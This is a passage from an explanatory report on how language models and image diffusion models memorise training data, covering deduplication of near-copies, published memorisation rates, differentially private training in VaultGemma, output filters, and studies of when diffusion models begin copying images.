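A tenfold reduction is good evidence for the developers' case, because it comes from changing what the model learns. But the size of the reduction depends on what counts as a repeat. A common method, which follows Lee's, deletes only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. It would miss a copy of a 100-token passage with two words changed, if the changes left no matching run of 50 tokens.

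In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such altered copies contribute to memorisation. They generated artificial 100-token passages and further trained four small open-weight models on data containing the passages and altered copies of them. They then tested how easily they could tell from a model's probabilities that it had trained on the original passage. They expressed the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy.

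| Altered copy | Equivalent in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Paraphrase written by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| 50% of the tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore add more to memorisation than one exact copy. Paraphrases add much less, and most of their effect seems to come from words they share with the original. So a second edition of a novel with modernised spelling would probably add nearly as much to verbatim memorisation as an exact copy, while a plot summary would add little.

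Altered copies are also common. The team searched SlimPajama, a public training set of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed near-identical documents, about half of the original data. More than 700,000 sequences still appeared at least 1,000 times each. The researchers picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies and looked for altered ones. They estimate that 50-token deduplication would leave an average of 2,500 altered copies of each sequence within 20 edits of the original, and that copies at about this distance are each worth more than 0.3 of an exact copy. A rough calculation gives

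remaining effect > 2,500 × 0.3 = 750 exact copies

So even after a developer deleted all 1,000 exact copies, the altered ones could still have three-quarters of the exact copies' effect. This assumes that the effects of thousands of copies add up, which may not be true. These sequences are also extreme cases. One of the researchers' examples is a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which share a template and differ in little more than the names. A passage from a novel is unlikely to have thousands of altered copies, although a famous one may have dozens.

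OpenAI's methods partly address this weakness. The company says it developed "fuzzy deduplication" for GPT-3 to catch near-verbatim matches, and later added a technique for finding repeated phrases, such as passages that many book reviews quote. Its brief gives no figures for how much memorisation either method prevented. Its models evidently still memorised some text, since the Munich court found song lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the later GPT-4.1 reproduced most of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*.

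### The rates that Google reports

Google has published memorisation rates for several generations of its models, using the standard test with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of open-weight models, gives a rate of exact memorisation below 0.1%. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found much lower rates than in any earlier Gemma or Gemini model, with little difference between the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same downward trend in Google's large commercial models. The newer *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions filtering the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation" but gives no rate.

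This is probably the best evidence that developers can make memorisation rarer. Google measured the rates by prompting models with their own training data, so they don't depend on what users happened to ask. Google also scanned the memorised outputs of the Gemma 3 models for personal information and found none, even though the scanner errs on the side of flagging too much.

But these rates are averages over a broad sample, and a low average can hide a few books that a model has memorised almost entirely, as it does for Llama 3.1 70B. The rates also depend on whether near-copies count. Google calls a passage approximately memorised if the output differs from the original by at most 10%, or about five tokens in fifty. For the first Gemma models, this looser standard gave about 1.5 times as many memorised passages as the exact one. The ratio rose to 14 for Gemini 1.5 and about 24 for Gemma 3.

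Total memorisation has fallen even though the ratio has risen. The higher ratio means that a test for exact copies now finds only about one in 24 of the passages that Gemma 3 can nearly reproduce. This could be because developers have become better at removing exact copies from the training data than at removing near-copies, but Google has not tested this explanation.

In a footnote to the Gemma 3 report, Google says it does not mean to imply that a model "contains" a copy of its training data. It says a model instead memorises "attributes" of the data, which in some cases make it statistically able to generate the data. The distinction may matter in court, but it makes little practical difference to anyone worried about a particular passage if the attributes are detailed enough for the model to regenerate all fifty tokens of it.

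### Training with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy is a stronger protection that mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the model. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) reported an early test on a small dataset with one secret inserted. Differentially private training prevented the model from memorising the secret, but it was 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary training, and the best private model's prediction error was about 10% higher.

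*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a language model with one billion weights and the same training data as Gemma 2. In ordinary training, a single unusual sequence can change the weights substantially. Here the training program limits how much each sequence can change them, combines the changes from a very large batch (about 518,000 sequences), and adds random noise to the result. The model can still learn a pattern that many sequences share, but the noise mostly hides the contribution of any single sequence.

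The guarantee compares training with and without a particular sequence of 1,024 tokens. For any possible outcome, such as the model reciting a password from that sequence,

P(outcome with the sequence) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ is at most 1.1 × 10^-10. Including a sequence in its training data can therefore make any outcome at most about 7.4 (e^2) times as likely, apart from a tiny added probability of at most δ.

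Suppose a random 16-digit code appears once in the training data. A model that never saw it would have at most a 10^-16 chance of guessing it on one attempt, or about 10^-10 in a million attempts. VaultGemma's chance in a million attempts is then at most

7.4 × 10^-10 + 1.1 × 10^-10 = 8.5 × 10^-10

This is less than one in a billion. A model that had memorised the code could produce it on the first attempt.

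The guarantee weakens quickly when text recurs, because every copy counts as a separate sequence. With k copies, ε becomes k times as large, and δ grows too. Sinha and colleagues say their training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, because they sampled some sources more heavily than others. At seven copies, the factor of 7.4 becomes e^14, or about 1.2 million. For a passage that appears on hundreds of websites, the guarantee is worthless, though the noise may still give some protection in practice.

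Tests of the finished model fit this pattern. Sinha and colleagues tested it on about a million passages from its training data and found no memorisation, exact or approximate, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a measurable share. With no cases in a million, the true rate for such passages is very likely below three in a million.

Diwan and colleagues instead chose 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word. Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, completed 10.7%, and the version of Gemma 2 with two billion weights completed 10.9%. The choice of passages alone raised VaultGemma's measured rate from zero to 7.6%. Differential privacy lowered the rate for repeated text by only about 30%, and part of that difference may arise because VaultGemma is a weaker model.

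Diwan's team ran no comparison on text the model hadn't seen, so some of the completions may be good guesses. But in one case VaultGemma supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of characters that identifies a file, which it couldn't have done by guessing. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, because the guarantee never covered text with many copies in the training data.

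The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy, in per cent, with that of two ordinary models.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's general-knowledge score is less than a third of Gemma 3's. Feldman's long-tail argument implies such a loss, because a model that can learn almost nothing from any single sequence will miss facts that appear on only a page or two. However, Gemma 3's design is also newer than VaultGemma's, so the table probably overstates how much private training lowers scores. Sinha and colleagues judge that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

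VaultGemma shows that a developer can nearly eliminate the memorisation of rare text, though the model becomes considerably less accurate. The method does much less to prevent memorisation of famous novels and widely copied articles, which are at the centre of the copyright lawsuits. The *Apertus* training method looks more promising for those, since it prevented recitation of even heavily repeated passages.

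### Refusals and filters

Refusal training also changes a model's weights, but it can stop the model from reciting a text without removing the text. Meta has published versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* compares them on the same books. By the study's loose measure, which counts five-word matches, the earlier version reproduced as much as 92% of a book, and the chatbot version between 10.5% and 24.5%. Testing only the chatbot would badly underestimate how much of the books Meta's original training had left in the weights.

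By the same measure, commercial models that had been given further training (fine-tuning) reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the text had remained in the weights.

OpenAI says it can't feasibly compare every reply with all the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training data, so its output filter uses a Bloom filter, a compact way of checking whether an item is on a list.

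1. The developer starts with a long row of bits, all set to 0.
2. For each passage on the list, several formulas called hash functions turn the text into positions in the row. The program sets the bits at those positions to 1.
3. When the model writes a reply, the program runs each stretch of it through the same formulas and looks at the bits they point to. If any of them is 0, the stretch is not on the list. If all are 1, it probably is, and the system can block the reply.

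False alarms happen when other passages have set all the same bits by coincidence:

chance of a false alarm = (share of bits set to 1)^(number of hash functions)

If half the bits are 1 and the filter uses 30 hash functions, the chance of a false match is 0.5^30, or about one in a billion. The filter then needs only about 43 bits for each passage, however long the passage is.

A Bloom filter never misses an exact match, but changing one word in a stretch changes the positions that the formulas give, so a lightly altered copy gets through. The developer can reduce this problem by listing shorter stretches. Google's standard for approximate memorisation allows at most five changes in fifty tokens. Five changes split the unchanged tokens into at most six runs, so at least one run has eight tokens or more. A filter that listed every eight-token stretch of the original would therefore catch all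 such copies, but it would also block many ordinary phrases. Listing only fifty-token stretches would block few ordinary phrases but miss every altered copy.

Daphne Ippolito and colleagues raised the general objection in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). According to *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), Ippolito's team showed that language models often produce near-copies of training text. The ratio of 24 for Gemma 3 suggests that the objection has become more important since then, at least for Google's models.

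When a filter blocks a long passage, the block is also some evidence that the model has memorised it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply with a notice of "recitation", which cited the book's title and where the match began and ended. Google's system could report such a match only because the model had begun to produce the text.

The same reasoning applies to the list that OpenAI's filter uses, which consists of passages the models had memorised despite deduplication and the other training choices. Its length would be better evidence of how much the models have memorised than the low rates in the logs, but OpenAI's brief does not give it.

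## Is memorisation in image generators an effect of small datasets?

Repetition in the training data explains much of what language models memorise, but some researchers propose that image generators memorise mainly because they are trained on too few pictures for too long. If they are right, a generator trained on hundreds of millions of images should hardly memorise anything.

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes a picture with random noise, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the model's predictions to remove a little at a time, while a text prompt steers the result. A model that performed this training task perfectly would turn any noise into one of its training images, unless the training set were astronomically large. It is therefore puzzling that these models usually produce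 new images.

Generated images almost never match a training image pixel for pixel, so researchers have to decide how close counts as a copy. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, use the typical difference between corresponding pixels:

distance = √(sum of squared pixel differences / number of pixel values)

They accept distances of up to 0.15, where 0 is a perfect match. (Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.)

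### The early evidence

The first results partly supported the small-data view. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained diffusion models on different numbers of celebrity portraits. With 300 portraits, most outputs were extremely close to a training picture. With 3,000, the model still produced blatant copies, but not often. With the full set of about 30,000, even the closest outputs only resembled training portraits. They also generated 100,000 pictures with a model trained on ImageNet and found no significant copying.

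Stable Diffusion didn't fit this pattern. Version 1.4 had trained on over two billion images, far more than ImageNet contains, yet it produced clear copies when the team gave it 9,000 captions from its training data. About 1.88% of the outputs scored above a similarity level at which copying was common. Using training captions may have raised this figure, because they can contain phrases tied to particular images. For example, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about a fifth of the time. But the team searched less than 0.6% of the training data for matches, so they must have missed some copies.

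Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each caption. Pictures generated from different noise should differ, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the team suspected a memorised image and compared those pictures with the training data. They also tested Imagen, a Google model that was not public, and tried outliers, meaning images unlike most others in the training set.

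| Model | Training images tested | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 | 0.03% |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 outliers | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% |
| Imagen | 500 outliers | 3 | 0.6% |

The team concluded that Imagen memorises more, but the results for duplicated images are weak evidence, because Imagen was tested on its 1,000 most duplicated images and Stable Diffusion on its 350,000 most duplicated. If all 109 of the images Stable Diffusion copied were among its own top 1,000, it would have copied 10.9% of that group. The outliers are a better comparison. The three that Imagen reproduced each appeared only once in its training data, so duplication can't be the only cause of memorisation. Imagen was larger than Stable Diffusion and had trained for longer on a smaller dataset.

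None of these shares measures memorisation across a whole training set. The 350,000 images are at most about 0.2% of Stable Diffusion's training data, and the team picked them because they were the most likely to be memorised. A random sample would probably give a lower share. But the test misses altered copies and any memorised image that appears fewer than ten times in 500 attempts, so the total number of memorised images could be well above 109.

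Carlini, one of the researchers, complains that lawyers misuse the figure of 109. Lawyers claimed in one court filing that only 109 of the 175 million generated images were duplicates or near-duplicates of training data. The 175 million includes 500 attempts per caption, so Carlini says the right total to cite is the 350,000 captions, though even that could mislead. The filing also treats the 109 as a count of outputs, when it is a count of training images. Each of those images had to turn up at least ten times to be counted, so the outputs must have included around a thousand copies or more.

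### Stability AI's answer

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has argued in court that such tests are contrived. The photo agency Getty Images sued it in London, partly because some generated pictures carried Getty's watermarks. According to the High Court judgment, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (UK Judiciary, 2025), Stability accepted that experimenters could "push" its models into producing watermarks, but said that many of Getty's prompts were ones real users wouldn't write.

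The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that prompts copied from Getty's captions were unrealistic. In a sample of 10,000 real prompts, the only match was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which a user could easily have written without copying a caption. But she found that phrases such as "news photo" and "vector art" were realistic, and inferred that at least one British user of several early versions had received a watermarked image by using such phrases. Before the first release, a Stability employee had reported seeing watermarks in roughly one in 20 to 25 architectural pictures.

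A watermark is a special case, because a model can learn it from thousands of different photographs without memorising any of them whole. The experts on both sides agreed that duplication was probably the main reason for memorisation in general, and that better data can help. In its main experiments, Getty tried 2,600 times to get a watermark from two later models, SD XL and version 1.6, and never succeeded, though further tests produced four. Stability's expert thought that the company had probably removed more of the watermarked pictures from the training data. The improvement would then have come from cleaner data rather than more data.

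### How long it takes to start copying

The small-data view has since gained much better support. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when a model begins to produce good pictures and when it begins to copy training images. They trained models with about 4 million weights on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale portraits. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and generally counted a picture as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

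The models needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good pictures, however many portraits they had. The start of copying depended on the size of the dataset:

steps before copying starts ≈ 300 × number of training images

A model trained on 1,024 portraits starts copying them after about 300,000 training steps, and one trained on 32,768 starts after nearly 10 million. Both work out to about 300 steps per portrait. At that rate, a model trained on fewer than about 330 portraits starts copying before it can produce good pictures. With more portraits, a developer can stop training after the pictures become good but before copying starts, and this safe period grows with the dataset.

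To remove noise well, a model has to learn some things that are common to all portraits, such as where the eyes go. To copy, it must also learn a sharp pull towards each individual training image, which matters when only a little noise is left. Neural networks learn broad, smooth patterns before sharp ones. In a simplified network that Bonnaire's team could analyse mathematically, the error in each part of what the network learns shrinks as

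remaining error ∝ e^(−λ × training time)

so each part takes a time of about 1/λ to learn. For the common patterns, λ doesn't depend on the number of images. For the pull towards individual images, it falls roughly in proportion to that number, so twice as many images take twice as long to memorise.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later with larger datasets, in proportion to their size, and not only because the model sees each image less often. They used the whole dataset at every training step, so after a given number of steps every model had seen each of its images equally often. Larger models began to copy sooner, but they also produced good pictures sooner.

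Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same pattern in models with about 500 million weights, trained on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 small colour photographs. By the end of training, copies made up 100% of the outputs for the smaller sets and 1% for the largest. When they stopped training on the largest set just as copying was due to begin, they found no copies, and image quality was at its highest.

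They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate faces from the same noise. Early in training, the models produced nearly identical faces despite sharing no training images, so they must have learned what faces look like in general. With further training, their outputs diverged as each model's faces became more like those in its own training set.

This is strong evidence that diffusion models can produce good images without much memorisation, even when they are large enough to memorise all their training data. It doesn't rule out rare copies. If 10,000 outputs contain no copies, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean many copies from a popular generator.

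The experiments also used datasets in which no image was much more common than the rest. In the Nasr study, some memorised images had as many as 3,000 copies in a training set that the team put at 160 million images. That is the same share as one image in a set of about 53,000. CIFAR-10 is close to that size, with 50,000 small photographs, and the same team recovered 1,280 of them from models trained on random halves of the collection. The comparison is rough, because the length of training also matters. But it suggests how both views can be right, since a model may memorise the most repeated images in a huge dataset much as it memorises images in a small one.

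### When no single image is responsible

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked whether a generated picture would have been different if one training image had been missing. Retraining a model for every missing image would take far too much computing, so they built generators out of many smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged their predictions. Switching off every smaller model trained on a particular image shows what the generator would have produced without that image.

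They did this for 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, and recorded the largest change that any one removal caused. The change was smaller in generators trained on more images. This was also true when they removed every picture of one person or every work by one artist. In a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, one output looked most like *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work hardly changed that output.

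This is a good reason not to treat resemblance as proof of copying. It is weaker evidence about memorisation, because the method removes only one image, person or artist at a time. Suppose a photograph has a thousand copies in the training data and each counts as a separate image. Removing one leaves 999, so the model may still reproduce the photograph almost perfectly, and the method would class that output as unattributable. Dai and Gifford recognise part of this problem, since they expect that removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute even though it reduces memorisation. They also accept that large models can still produce near-identical copies.

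The design of their generators may also have affected the result. Each generator averages the outputs of its parts, and only some of those parts were trained on any given image, so averaging could blur details that one ordinary model would have memorised. The pair checked their result by retraining 1,282 ordinary models and again found that each image mattered less in the larger dataset, but these models were trained on at most 1,024 handwritten digits.

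In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford says that the models "are not simply copying what they are fed", and that this raises questions about fair use. That seems right for typical outputs, but a finding about typical outputs can't show that a particular disputed picture isn't a copy. In the same article, James Grimmelmann, the law professor who wrote with Cooper on memorisation, concludes more narrowly that courts will need other methods for assessing copying if attribution fails for the models people care about.

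### Duplicates, fine-tuning and newer models

Removing duplicates from the training data helps, but some memorisation remains. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact memorisation is much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. The paper also studies template memorisation, in which a model keeps the composition of a training picture but varies details such as colours, in Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on such data.

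Small datasets also remain common, because people often adapt a large generator to one style, product or face by fine-tuning it on a few dozen pictures. Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small parts of its original training collection and again found that when copying began depended on the number of images. In a similar experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the outputs became twice as similar to their nearest training images by the end of training, and some were copies. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, trains only a small set of added weights, but *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which memorisation increased with the number of added weights. A model first trained on billions of images can therefore still memorise the few dozen used to fine-tune it, though stopping the fine-tuning early might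 prevent this if the user knows when to stop.

There is little evidence about current image generators. *Finding DoRI* (2025) explains that Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts known to reproduce memorised images, so nobody can run comparable studies on others. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) relies on 446 such prompts and their images for its main results. Such lists help researchers study how memorisation works, but they can't show how common it is. Newer generators probably memorise less, since their developers select and deduplicate the data more carefully, but nobody seems to have published a memorisation rate for a current commercial one.

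Memorisation is even harder to measure in video. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises an earlier test that counted a video as memorised only if every frame matched a training video in both content and motion. A single copied frame can expose somebody's face. Developers may also train video models on still images, so a generated video could reproduce a photograph without matching any training video.
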